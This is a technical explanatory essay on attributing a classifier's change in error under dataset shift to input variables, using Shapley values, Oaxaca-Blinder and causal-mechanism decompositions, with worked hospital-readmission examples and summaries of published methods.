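# Attributing a classifier's change in performance under dataset shift to its input variables with Shapley values

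## What has to be explained, and what a Shapley value is

A classifier is a program that uses input variables to sort cases into classes. For example, it might use a patient's age, diagnoses and laboratory results to predict whether the patient will return to hospital within a month. Before anyone relies on it, its developers measure how often it errs on cases whose true class they know. It often errs more on later cases, or in another hospital, because the population differs, which statisticians call dataset shift. Usually several variables have changed together, such as when the patients are older, more of them have a chronic illness, and a laboratory has replaced its equipment. Performance attribution is the attempt to work out how much of the extra error comes from each change.

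One family of methods uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied it to a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the Midwestern United States and tested it on patients from the South, after removing some of the older Midwestern patients so that one shift would be known in advance. The model's Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) rose by 0.0366, and the method assigned 0.0108 of the rise, or 29.5%, to the shift in age. The method always gives one number per shift, and the numbers sum to the total change in performance.

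### The quantity to divide

The source is the data on which the developers knew the classifier's performance, and the target is the new data on which its performance differs. A loss is a number that scores one prediction against its true label. The simplest is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and its average is the error rate. Write f for the classifier, x for the inputs, y for the label and ℓ for the loss. The quantity to divide is then

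Δ = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the target − average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the source.

A positive Δ means that the classifier does worse on the target. Both terms use the same f. If a team retrains the classifier between the two measurements, Δ mixes the effect of the new classifier with the effect of the new data. The source average should also come from cases that the developers held back from training, because even without any shift, a classifier fits its training cases more closely than fresh cases from the same population. Zhang and colleagues also require the loss to have a value for each individual case. Errors and squared errors meet this condition, but the AUC does not, because it is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which depends on pairs of cases.

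The joint distribution of inputs and labels is the product of p(x), the distribution of the inputs, and p(y | x), the distribution of the label given the inputs. Singh, Xia and colleagues, in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, use the standard terms: covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same, and concept shift is a change in p(y | x). A hospital that starts to admit more old patients produces covariate shift. If it starts counting deaths after discharge as well as deaths on the ward, it produces concept shift, because the same patient then has a different probability of the label "died". Both can happen at once. A shift towards easier cases lowers the average loss, so some parts of Δ can be negative.

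### A two-variable example

The arithmetic from here on uses an invented classifier with two yes-or-no inputs, "over 75" and "kidney disease". Its error rate is 5% when neither is true of a patient, 10% when either one alone is true, and 40% when both are true. In the source, 20% of patients are over 75. Kidney disease affects 10% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones.

In both targets, the proportion over 75 rises to 60%. The prevalence of kidney disease among the over-75s also rises to 90% in case 1, while nothing else changes in case 2.

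| Patients | Error rate | Proportion in source | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 5% | 72% | 36% | 36% |
| Over 75 only | 10% | 10% | 6% | 30% |
| Kidney disease only | 10% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Both | 40% | 10% | 54% | 30% |
| **Average error** | | **9.4%** | **24.4%** | **17.2%** |

The averages weight the four error rates by the proportions of patients. In percentage points, row by row:

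- Source: 3.6 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 4.0 = 9.4
- Case 1: 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 21.6 = 24.4
- Case 2: 1.8 + 3.0 + 0.4 + 12.0 = 17.2

So Δ is 15.0 points in case 1 and 7.8 points in case 2. Both cases are pure covariate shift, in which only the mix of patients changes. The classifier and p(y | x) stay the same, so the four error rates do too.

Case 2 is constructed so that only the age distribution changes, but the overall prevalence of kidney disease also rises, from 18% to 34%, because older patients have it more often. The numbers are compatible with saying either that kidney disease has shifted or that it has not, and the division of the 7.8 points depends on which answer the analyst chooses.

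### The Shapley value

In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley explains his value through a random process. The players join a coalition one at a time, and every order of joining is equally likely. A player's value is the average amount, over all orders, that their joining adds to what the coalition can earn.

One of Shapley's own examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. Suppose one player owns a right glove and two players own a left glove each. The three players can arrive in six orders. The owner of the right glove adds a dollar whenever at least one left glove is already there, which happens in four of the six orders, so that player's Shapley value is about 67 cents. Each owner of a left glove adds a dollar only by arriving second, directly after the right glove, which happens in one of the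 six orders, so each has a Shapley value of about 17 cents.

In symbols, let N be the set of all n players and v(S) the value of a coalition S, meaning the number that the game gives to that set of players. The Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, the empty one included, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrange themselves in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. For two players this comes down to

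φ(1) = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ].

In performance attribution, the players are the candidate shifts. A coalition is a set of shifts switched to their target state while the others keep their source state. The Shapley value of a shift is its share of the change in performance, Δ.

The shares have four properties. They add up to v(N) − v(∅), which here is Δ (efficiency). A shift that adds nothing to any coalition has a share of zero (the null-player property). Two shifts that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them have equal shares (symmetry). If a game is the sum of two others, each shift's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two (additivity). For example, the error rate is the rate of false alarms plus the rate of misses, both counted over all patients, so an analyst can divide the change in each separately and add a shift's two shares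 to get its share of the change in the error rate.

No other rule has all four properties. Shapley lists only symmetry, efficiency and additivity, but his efficiency axiom already contains the null-player condition, as the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics makes clear. The condition is needed because a rule that divides the total equally among all players satisfies the other three. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the same result holds when the axioms are imposed only on the game at hand, its subgames, and their sums and differences, so an analyst who has only one game can still use it. Zhang and colleagues use "attribution symmetry" to mean something different from the symmetry axiom, namely that every share keeps its size and changes its sign when source and target are swapped.

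The uniqueness theorem singles out one rule for dividing a game's total value when v(S) is already given for every coalition S, and Shapley's paper starts from such a v. In the glove market, the rules of trade determine v. For a classifier, the data supply only two values, v(∅) = 0 for the source and v(N) = Δ for the target. Ten candidate shifts make 1,024 coalitions, so 1,022 values are missing, and each depends on a partly shifted distribution that nobody has observed. The usual definition of v(S) is the average loss on that distribution minus the source loss, but the analyst has to decide what the distribution is. The efficiency property cannot be used to check that decision, because the shares add up to Δ whatever the 1,022 values are.

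Zhang and colleagues show why this matters with a model that predicts a number y as c·x and is scored by squared error. They consider two processes: in the first, y has mean m and x is y plus noise; in the second, x has mean m and y is x plus noise. All variances are 1. When m moves from m₁ to m₂, the average loss changes by (1 − c)²(m₂² − m₁²) under either process, for example by 2.0 when c is 0.5 and the mean goes from 1 to 3. The whole change should be attributed to y under the first process and to x under the second. The Shapley formula cannot distinguish the two until someone specifies how each variable can shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the causal mechanisms as players, meaning the distribution of each variable given its direct causes. Singh and colleagues, who want to do without a causal graph, call the choice of value function "far from straightforward". To divide a covariate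 or concept shift among variables, they score a coalition by how closely it reproduces the effect of the full shift across groups of cases. Their shares for single variables are therefore portions of explained variation, while those of Zhang and colleagues are amounts of loss.

### Three substitutes that answer other questions

The size of a variable's drift, meaning the distance between its source and target distributions, is a reasonable screen for what has changed, but it does not measure how much the change affected performance. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Budhathoki and colleagues, which divides the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) among mechanisms. That calculation does not involve the classifier. If all four error rates in the two-variable example are set to 10%, both inputs drift in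 case 1 exactly as far as before, but the error rate stays at 10%. The size of the drift also does not show whether the loss rose or fell. For a normally distributed input with variance 1, moving the mean from 0 to 3 and moving it from 3 to 0 both give a divergence of 4.5. In the linear model above, one of these moves raises the loss and the other lowers it by the same amount.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley formula to divide a single prediction of a model among the inputs. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which attributes changes in business measures such as success rates, distinguishes this task from explaining why an aggregate over a dataset changed. SHAP values of predictions also require no labels. If the label's dependence on the inputs changes but the inputs do not, every SHAP value stays the same while the loss changes.

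Zhang and colleagues built a SHAP-based heuristic as a baseline. It tests which distributions differ between source and target, takes the mean absolute SHAP value in the target for each input whose distribution differs, and rescales these values to sum to the drop in performance. The result looks like an attribution, but the heuristic cannot assign any of the drop to the distribution of the label or to a variable that the model does not use as an input.

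The third substitute does concern performance. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2025) presents XPER, which divides a performance measure on one dataset among the inputs. It starts from a benchmark, the performance the model would have if the label were independent of every input. For a coalition of inputs, XPER keeps those inputs together with their true labels, fills in the remaining inputs with values from other cases, and averages the result, without retraining the model. In the paper's introductory example, an AUC of 0.78 splits into a benchmark of 0.50, the AUC of random guessing, and contributions of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.04 from three inputs. The results also differ from SHAP's in practice. In a model of default on car loans, the loan amount accounts for around 40% of the AUC above the benchmark but only 28% of the total of mean absolute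 SHAP values.

Hué and colleagues explain overfitting by comparing XPER values on training and test data. In their example, the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.78, the contribution of the second input falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and the other contributions stay the same, so they trace the overfitting to that input. Subtracting XPER values between source and target in the same way can mislead under dataset shift, as a slight extension of another of their examples shows. Let y = x₁ + 3x₂ + noise, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and noise of variance 10, and suppose the model has learned the coefficients exactly. Its R², the proportion of the label's variance that it explains, is 0.50, and the XPER value of x₁ is 0.10. If the variance of x₂ doubles in the target and nothing else changes, the variance of y grows from 20 to 29 and the XPER value of x₁ drops to 0.07, although neither x₁ nor its effect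 on y has shifted. XPER measures how much performance relies on each input, and a change in one input's XPER value may be caused by a shift in another variable.

### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

Social scientists faced a version of this problem long before anyone monitored classifiers. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two groups' death rates into a part due to differences in their composition by age, sex and race and a part due to differences in their rates within each category. In 1973 Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression method that divides wage gaps in much the same way. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the two approaches coincide when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

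Suppose that men are group 0 and women group 1, with average characteristics X̄₀ and X̄₁ and regression coefficients β₀ and β₁. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, derive the formula by adding and subtracting a hypothetical quantity, X̄₁β₀, the average wage that women would earn if employers paid them like men:

Ȳ₀ − Ȳ₁ = (X̄₀ − X̄₁)β₀ + X̄₁(β₀ − β₁).

The first term is the "explained" part of the gap, which comes from differences in the groups' characteristics. The second is the "unexplained" part, which Oaxaca read as an estimate of discrimination. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a recent application to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, points out that this part also includes the effects of anything the researchers did not observe. The first term can use either group's coefficients as the reference, and the choice changes both parts. Kitagawa used the average of the two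 groups' rates, which gives the Shapley value if composition and rates are the two players.

Singh and colleagues write the same formula for a classifier's loss, with the source as 0 and the target as 1:

Δ = β₀(X̄₁ − X̄₀) + (β₁ − β₀)X̄₁.

The first term is now the effect of covariate shift and the second is the effect of concept shift. Each is a sum over the inputs, so input j contributes β₀ⱼ(X̄₁ⱼ − X̄₀ⱼ) to the first and (β₁ⱼ − β₀ⱼ)X̄₁ⱼ to the second. This would solve the attribution problem if the expected loss were always a linear function of the inputs.

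The loss in the two-variable example is not linear. Being over 75 and having kidney disease each add 5 points to the error rate on their own, so a linear loss would put patients with both at 15%, but their actual error rate is 40%. The Oaxaca-Blinder formula fits only after the analyst adds "has both conditions" as a third regressor with a coefficient of 25 points. In case 1, the proportion of patients over 75 then accounts for 2.0 points of the increase, the prevalence of kidney disease for another 2.0, and the third regressor for the remaining 11.0. Those 11 points belong to age and kidney disease jointly, and the formula has no rule for dividing them.

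## Separating a change in the inputs from a change in how the label depends on them

In case 1 of the two-variable example, the whole increase of 15.0 points comes from the changed mix of patients. Case 3 has the same mix as case 1, but the error rate among patients with both conditions rises from 40% to 50%. The classifier makes the same predictions for them as before, so their labels must have changed. For example, the hospital may have started to count readmissions to other hospitals. The average error is now 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 27.0 = 29.8%, and Δ is 20.4 points.

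Switching both input distributions to their target state while keeping the source's label relationship only brings the error rate to 24.4%. The remaining 5.4 points come from the change in the label relationship, which should be included as a separate player. An analyst who leaves that player out and scales the inputs' shares up to sum to Δ will wrongly attribute the effect of a change in record-keeping to age and kidney disease. Covariate shift should therefore be separated from concept shift before the change in performance is divided among single variables.

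### Replacing three factors in turn

Feng, Singh and colleagues, in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, split the inputs into baseline variables W, such as demographics, and the remaining inputs Z, such as diagnosis codes. The joint distribution is then the product of p(W), p(Z | W) and p(Y | W, Z). Write E with three subscripts for the average loss when each factor, in that order, is in its source state (0) or its target state (1). The aggregate decomposition is

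Δ = (E₁₀₀ − E₀₀₀) + (E₁₁₀ − E₁₀₀) + (E₁₁₁ − E₁₁₀).

The first bracket is the effect of the baseline variables, the second is the effect of the remaining inputs given the baseline, and the third is the effect of the label given all inputs. With age as W and kidney disease as Z, the four averages for case 3 come from the earlier cases. E₀₀₀ is 9.4%, the source average. E₁₀₀ is 17.2%, the case 2 average, because case 2 changed only the age distribution. E₁₁₀ is 24.4%, the case 1 average, and E₁₁₁ is 29.8%. Age therefore accounts for 7.8 points, kidney disease given age for 7.2, and the relationship between the inputs and the label for 5.4.

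The formula always replaces the factors in this order, so it uses no Shapley values at this level and measures the change in how the label depends on the inputs on the target's patients. On the source's patients, only 10% of whom have both conditions, the same change would lower performance by 1.0 point.

In two case studies by Feng, Singh and colleagues, accuracy fell by similar amounts (17 and 18 percentage points) for different reasons. In the first, a model trained to predict readmission in a hospital's general population fell from 70% to 53% accuracy on patients with heart failure, and they attributed most of the drop to a change in the inputs. In the second, a model trained on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance fell from 84% to 66% accuracy in Louisiana, mainly because the label depended on the inputs differently there. The size of a drop therefore doesn't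 show which kind of shift caused it.

E₁₁₀ is the difficult quantity to estimate, because it applies the source's label relationship to the target's patients. If the target contains a kind of patient that the source never had, there are no data on how often the classifier would have erred on them under that relationship. Feng, Singh and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that no kind of case is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source. Without that assumption, a fitted model of the loss will still return a number for the new patients, but only by extrapolation. Patients who occur only in the source don't cause this problem, because they drop out when the inputs switch to the target state, and the effect of their absence counts towards the inputs.

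### Comparing the labels where the two datasets overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the extrapolation by comparing the two label relationships only on inputs that both datasets contain. They construct a hypothetical shared distribution S. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the inputs in source and target, the density of S is proportional to

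p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large where both are large and zero where either is zero. Let R₀(x) and R₁(x) be the expected loss at input x under the source's and the target's label relationship. Then

Δ = (average of R₀ over S − average of R₀ over the source)
 + (average of R₁ − R₀ over S)
 + (average of R₁ over the target − average of R₁ over S).

The middle line is the effect of the change in how the label depends on the inputs. The other two lines are the effects of changes in the inputs, first from the source to S and then from S to the target. Cai and colleagues estimate the averages over S by reweighting the labelled cases of both datasets.

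In case 3, patients with both conditions make up 10% of the source, 54% of the target and about 22% of S. The three terms are 4.0, 2.2 and 14.2 points, so the label relationship now accounts for 2.2 points, compared with 5.4 in the aggregate decomposition. Both figures are correct, but 2.2 is the drop in performance due to the changed labels on a mix of patients common to both datasets, while 5.4 is the drop on the patients the hospital has now. A hospital deciding whether the new labels matter today needs the second figure, if the overlap is good enough to estimate it. The first figure also depends slightly on the choice of S. It would be 1.8 points if the density of S were proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), an alternative that Cai and colleagues mention. They report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice.

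Inputs found only in the source count only toward the first input term, and those found only in the target count only toward the last. The method therefore still works when the target contains new kinds of cases, as long as the datasets have some inputs in common. However, the last term can hide concept shift. It includes the classifier's poor performance on the new cases, and nobody can know whether the classifier would have done better on them under the source's relationship between inputs and label.

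Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They first trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The three terms were 0.2, 0.0 and 17.2 points of accuracy, so the method attributed nearly the whole drop to people whom the training data did not cover. When they instead over-sampled young people, the terms were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2. Both results are right, because the researchers had changed only the age distribution.

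The size of the label term can depend heavily on which variables the analyst includes as inputs. Cai and colleagues trained a model on West Virginia without information on education and applied it to Maryland, where people are more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method assigned 6.3 points to the label relationship, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two input terms. People with the same recorded characteristics were more likely to have a job in one state than in the other, partly because their education differed. When the researchers added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, which suggests that much of the apparent concept shift was a shift in education.

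For images, the inputs are usually features that a neural network computes, and the choice of network can change how much of the performance drop is attributed to the input and label terms. Cai and colleagues examined land-use classifiers trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. With an ordinary network, the two input terms were 2.8 and 4.6 points, and the label term was 0.0. They then used a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that make source and target hard to tell apart. The input terms shrank to 0.3 and 1.5 points, but the label term grew to 5.3, and the total drop hardly changed. The images and their labels were the same in both runs, so this concept shift came from the features.

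### Tumour images from five hospitals

The dependence on features also matters for a medical study by Zhang and colleagues. They used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, where the task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour. They converted each image into features with ResNet-18, a network already trained on a large collection of general images. For each hospital, they trained a linear model on these features and tested it at each of the other four. They assumed that the image determines the label, because pathologists assign labels from the images. This leaves two players, the distribution of the features and the label relationship. Averaged over both orders, the shares in case 3 would be 17.2 points for the inputs and 3.2 for the label relationship.

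The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to the change in the inputs. Nobody knows the true division for these hospitals, so the study cannot show that the attribution is correct. Zhang and colleagues offer indirect evidence for it. Methods that adapt a model to unlabelled target images had already improved results on this dataset, and such methods mainly help against covariate shift. The label term describes how the presence of a tumour depends on these ResNet-18 features, so other features might give a different division. The method also requires every kind of target image to have a counterpart in the source, which is hard to meet if each hospital's images have their own look. Cai and colleagues criticise the method for not addressing such differences between the two datasets.

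### When the target has no labels

All of these methods need labelled cases from the target. In practice the labels may arrive months later, as when a bank waits to see which borrowers default. Without them Δ is unknown and the analyst has to predict it, but the inputs alone aren't enough to do so. Cases 1 and 3 contain the same patients and the same predictions, so their unlabelled data are identical, yet the error rates are 24.4% and 29.8%. Any method that predicts Δ without labels must therefore make an assumption that restricts concept shift, and the shares it reports add up to the predicted change, which may differ from the real one.

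*ShapShift* (2026) avoids the assumption by using Shapley values to explain changes in a model's predictions, which are observable without labels, rather than changes in its performance. The predictions change in the same way in cases 1 and 3, so this method cannot detect the extra 5.4 points of error.

#### Borrowing labels from similar source cases

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, keep the loss as the quantity to explain and borrow the missing labels from the source. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), has three steps:

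1. Optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, matches source cases with target cases. The cost is usually the squared distance between their inputs. Each target case thereby gets a partner, its most likely version before the shift.
2. The target case takes over its partner's label.
3. The inputs become the players. For a coalition of inputs, the method keeps the target values of those inputs, fills in the partner's values for the rest, and computes the loss against the borrowed label. The Shapley formula then gives each input a share for that one case.

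The assumption is that the shift nearly preserves labels, meaning that the label probabilities of a case after the shift differ from those of its earlier version by at most ε. For a loss between 0 and 1, Decker and colleagues prove that the predicted average loss is then within 2ε of the true one. An ε of 0.05 therefore allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, which is two thirds of Δ in case 1.

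This assumption is reasonable for a dirty lens or a failing sensor, which changes the inputs but not the object in front of the camera. It doesn't suit a change in the mix of patients, even under pure covariate shift. In case 1, 54% of target patients have both conditions, but only 10% of source patients do. At least 44 of every 100 target patients are therefore paired with a source patient from another group, whose label reflects a different risk.

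The experiments mostly match the favourable situation. Decker and colleagues applied eight artificial corruptions, such as fog and spatter, to four sets of images, so they knew the original of every corrupted image. They then restored parts of the images and compared the actual change in loss with the sum of the shares for those parts. The average correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 depending on the dataset and the corruption. Two simpler baselines never exceeded 0.32. One takes the change in ordinary Shapley explanations of the predictions, and the other keeps those explanations only for inputs that have drifted. The borrowed labels were correct more than 85% of the time.

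The results were much weaker on tabular data. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column, replaced them with the column's average, and checked whether the column's share correlated with the actual change in loss across individual cases. The correlation was 0.12 or lower in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. They stress that XPE and a variant of it did better than the baselines, but a correlation this close to zero does little to explain why a particular prediction went wrong.

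#### Reweighting the source to resemble the target

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (EPA; Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) predicts the target loss by reweighting labelled source cases, which suits a changed mix of patients. EPA sorts the values of each input into ten bins, and does the same with the classifier's predictions. It then chooses the weights closest to equal that give every bin the same proportion of cases as in the target. The weighted average of the source losses is the predicted target loss.

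If the four groups of patients in the two-variable example receive predictions in different bins, matching the predictions reproduces the target's mix exactly. EPA would then predict an error rate of 24.4%, which is right in case 1 and 5.4 points too low in case 3. EPA's theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. It bounds the prediction's error by the sum of two quantities. The first is how far the reweighted source still differs from the target in ways that matter to the type of model in use. The second is the combined error of the best single model on both datasets, which is large if the label relationship has changed so much that no one model fits both, and which cannot be measured from unlabelled data.

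To test EPA, Amoukou and colleagues built 292 covariate shifts from three datasets on income, credit and mortality. They split a dataset by one variable at a time, for example at its median, and used one part plus a random tenth of the other as the source. The remaining nine tenths became the target. They also built joint shifts, in which they changed the average label as well, to 0.2 in the source and 0.5 in the target. They compared EPA with two versions of SEES, an earlier reweighting method by Chen and colleagues, with kernel mean matching, which matches the averages of the inputs, and with weights from a classifier trained to distinguish source from target.

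The table gives the average gap between predicted and true loss for the shifts that raised the loss most. The loss is the distance between the predicted probability and the label. The table also gives each method's false alarm rate and the proportion of harmful covariate shifts it detected.

| Method | Gap, covariate shifts | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms | Gap, joint shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
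| EPA | 0.009 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 0.064 |
| SEES, continuous inputs | 0.017 | 69.6% | 10.0% | 0.222 |
| SEES, binned inputs | 0.044 | 79.1% | 17.8% | 0.235 |
| Source-target classifier | 0.026 | 75.7% | 17.1% | 0.249 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.111 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.310 |

EPA's advantage is clearest under joint shift. It is smaller under covariate shift, where the continuous version of SEES was slightly more accurate for moderately harmful shifts (0.012 against 0.014). The figures have no error bars, because one full evaluation took about a week per method. The constructed shifts also favour any reweighting method, because the tenth that Amoukou and colleagues moved into the source guarantees some overlap. On naturally occurring shifts between US states and years, EPA still detected 97.8% of the harmful shifts, while the baselines they could run detected between 60.7% and 83.5%.

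EPA explains a shift by searching over sets of inputs rather than computing Shapley values. For each candidate set, it reweights the source data to match the target on those inputs alone, then measures how far the reweighted data still is from the target. It returns the smallest set whose match is within 5% of the best. This assumes that a few variables caused the shift and that the others kept their relationship to those variables and the label. Amoukou and colleagues sorted the covariate shifts into four groups by their effect on the loss. In one of these groups, EPA found the variable behind the split 71% of the time, compared with 60% and 29% for the two versions of SEES.

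The output lists variables without measuring how much each one affected performance. The search compares input distributions without using the loss, so the list can also include variables whose shift did not change performance.

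## Defining each variable's shift with a causal graph

An analyst needs to define a variable's shift before assigning the variable a share of Δ. In case 2 of the two-variable example, the overall prevalence of kidney disease has shifted, but its prevalence at each age has not. Either could be called "the distribution of kidney disease", and a causal graph gives a reason to choose one.

### Mechanisms

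A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly causes, with no loops. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. A plausible graph for the two-variable example has an arrow from age to kidney disease and arrows from both to the label, which is readmission. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per variable:

p(age) × p(kidney disease | age) × p(readmission | age, kidney disease).

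In general, p(x₁, …, xₙ) is the product of p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ) over all n variables. If xⱼ has no parents, its factor is the marginal distribution p(xⱼ).

The same joint distribution can also be written as p(kidney disease) × p(age | kidney disease) × p(readmission | age, kidney disease). When we use the graph's product instead, we also assume that its factors are mechanisms, which can change one at a time. If the town around the hospital ages, p(age) changes, but p(kidney disease | age) can stay the same. In the alternative product, the same event changes both p(kidney disease) and p(age | kidney disease).

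Three variables have 19 marginal and conditional distributions, including joint ones, and any of them may differ between source and target. Using the graph also reduces these candidates to three, which serve as the players.

### From a change in a distribution to a change in loss

In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) study which mechanisms are responsible when a distribution changes, such as the distribution of a retailer's inventory levels. Their question involves no classifier. They measure the change in the joint distribution of all variables by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which splits exactly into one term per mechanism and so needs no Shapley values. This split does not work for the distribution of one variable, or for a summary of it such as the mean. In those cases, the effect of replacing one source mechanism with its target version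 depends on which others the analyst has already replaced, so Budhathoki and colleagues average the effect over all orders with the Shapley formula.

Two samples from the same population give slightly different estimates of every mechanism, so a mechanism that hasn't changed still gets a small share of the performance change. The method therefore first tests whether a variable, given its parents, is independent of the dataset it came from. In case 2, this means checking whether kidney disease is equally common in source and target among patients of the same age. If it is, the mechanism gets a share of zero.

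In a case study, Budhathoki and colleagues compared men and women in US census data from 1994. The outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the graph has arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. They attributed nearly all of the income gap to p(occupation | education), and almost none to p(education) or p(income | education, occupation). In this model, men and women earn differently mainly because men and women with the same level of education do different jobs. Budhathoki and colleagues suspect that the subject studied also matters, and suggest repeating the analysis with more detailed data.

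Zhang and colleagues kept the mechanisms but divided the change in the classifier's average loss, Δ. The loss is a fixed function of the inputs and the label, so one can add it to the graph as a last variable whose mechanism never changes. Dividing Δ is then a special case of dividing the change in a variable's mean.

The result is very different from dividing the divergence of the joint distribution. Zhang and colleagues derive formulas for both in a linear setting, which I use to calculate the numbers here. Let x have variance 1, let y be a slope times x plus noise of variance 1, and let the model predict 0.5·x. In the source, the mean of x and the slope are both 1. There are two targets. The mean of x rises to 3 in both, while the slope rises to 1.5 in one and falls to 0.5 in the other.

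| Slope in target | Divergence from x | Divergence from y given x | Loss from x | Loss from y given x | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The slope moves equally far in both targets, so the divergences are the same. But in the second target it moves to the model's coefficient, which improves the predictions. The share of x also differs, at 5.0 and 1.0, although x shifts in the same way in both targets. Larger values of x worsen the predictions more when the model's slope is further from the true one, so a variable's share depends on the other shifts as well as its own.

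### The value of a coalition

When the players are mechanisms, a coalition S defines the partly shifted distribution

p_S(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ (j in S) p_target(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ) × ∏ (j not in S) p_source(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ).

The label is one of the n variables here. As before, the value v(S) is the average loss under p_S minus the source loss, and the Shapley formula turns these values into shares.

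In case 1, for example, the coalition that contains only the mechanism of kidney disease defines a population in which 20% of patients are over 75, as in the source, but 90% of those have kidney disease, as in the target. So 72% of all patients have neither characteristic, 2% are only over 75, 8% have only kidney disease, and 18% have both. The average error is 3.6 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 7.2 = 11.8%, and the value of the coalition is 11.8 − 9.4 = 2.4 points. No hospital has had this population, so Zhang and colleagues estimate its loss by reweighting source cases by ratios of target to source densities.

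Case 2 is simpler because p(age) is the only mechanism that differs. Every coalition that contains it defines the target population and has a value of 7.8 points, while the rest define the source population and have a value of zero. Age therefore adds 7.8 points whenever it joins a coalition, so its share is 7.8 points and the shares of kidney disease and the label are zero. The rise in the overall prevalence of kidney disease counts towards age because the shift in age caused it.

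Zhang and colleagues choose mechanisms as players partly because a change in one mechanism usually changes the overall distributions of all the variables downstream of it. An analyst who used those distributions as players would spread the performance loss over all of them. The researchers also argue that a share of the loss is easier to interpret and act on when it belongs to a mechanism that domain experts have drawn into the graph.

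The players can include variables that the classifier never receives. If the classifier in the example used only kidney disease and a blood test, age could still be a player, since a change in age affects both inputs. A node can also stand for many numbers, such as the pixels of an image.

### What the analyst has to assume

Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the causal graph and has data on every variable in the system. They also assume that the shifts of interest are independent shifts in one or more mechanisms. Several mechanisms may change at once, but it must make sense to imagine switching some and leaving the rest alone. Budhathoki and colleagues also assume that the graph's arrows are the same in both datasets. Estimating the Shapley values also requires overlap between the source and target distributions.

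A hidden common cause violates the first two assumptions at once. Suppose the hospital signs a contract with a kidney clinic, and nobody records which patients the clinic referred. The clinic's patients are older than average, and most have kidney disease, so the contract changes both p(age) and p(kidney disease | age). The formula returns a separate share for each shift, but the hospital can't undo one shift without undoing the other.

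### Why the data cannot choose the graph

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the need for a graph with the two linear processes described earlier, in which the model predicts c·x and the mean m of the cause shifts. If x causes y, then y is x plus noise e, and the prediction error is

y − c·x = (1 − c)x + e, with average square (1 − c)²(m² + 1) + 1.

If y causes x, then x is y plus noise e, and the prediction error is

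y − c·x = (1 − c)y − c·e, with average square (1 − c)²(m² + 1) + c².

Only m differs between source and target, so Δ is the same in both processes, although a different mechanism is responsible in each.

This proves that Δ alone can't determine the shares, but the full data might. The variance of y is twice that of x when x causes y, and half that of x when y causes x, so an analyst who knew that one of these two processes had produced the data could tell which by comparing the variances.

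A small extension of the example removes this clue. In the process where x causes y, Δ is 2.0 when c = 0.5 and the mean m moves from 1 to 3. A process in which y causes x can produce exactly the same source and target data if y has mean m and variance 2, and x is y/2 + m/2 plus noise of variance ½. Two mechanisms now shift, because m appears in both the mean of y and the formula for x. Switching only the mechanism of y raises the loss by 3.75, switching only that of x lowers it by 0.25, and switching both raises it by 2.0.

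| Assumed graph | Share of x's mechanism | Share of y's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| x causes y | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| y causes x | −1.0 | 3.0 |

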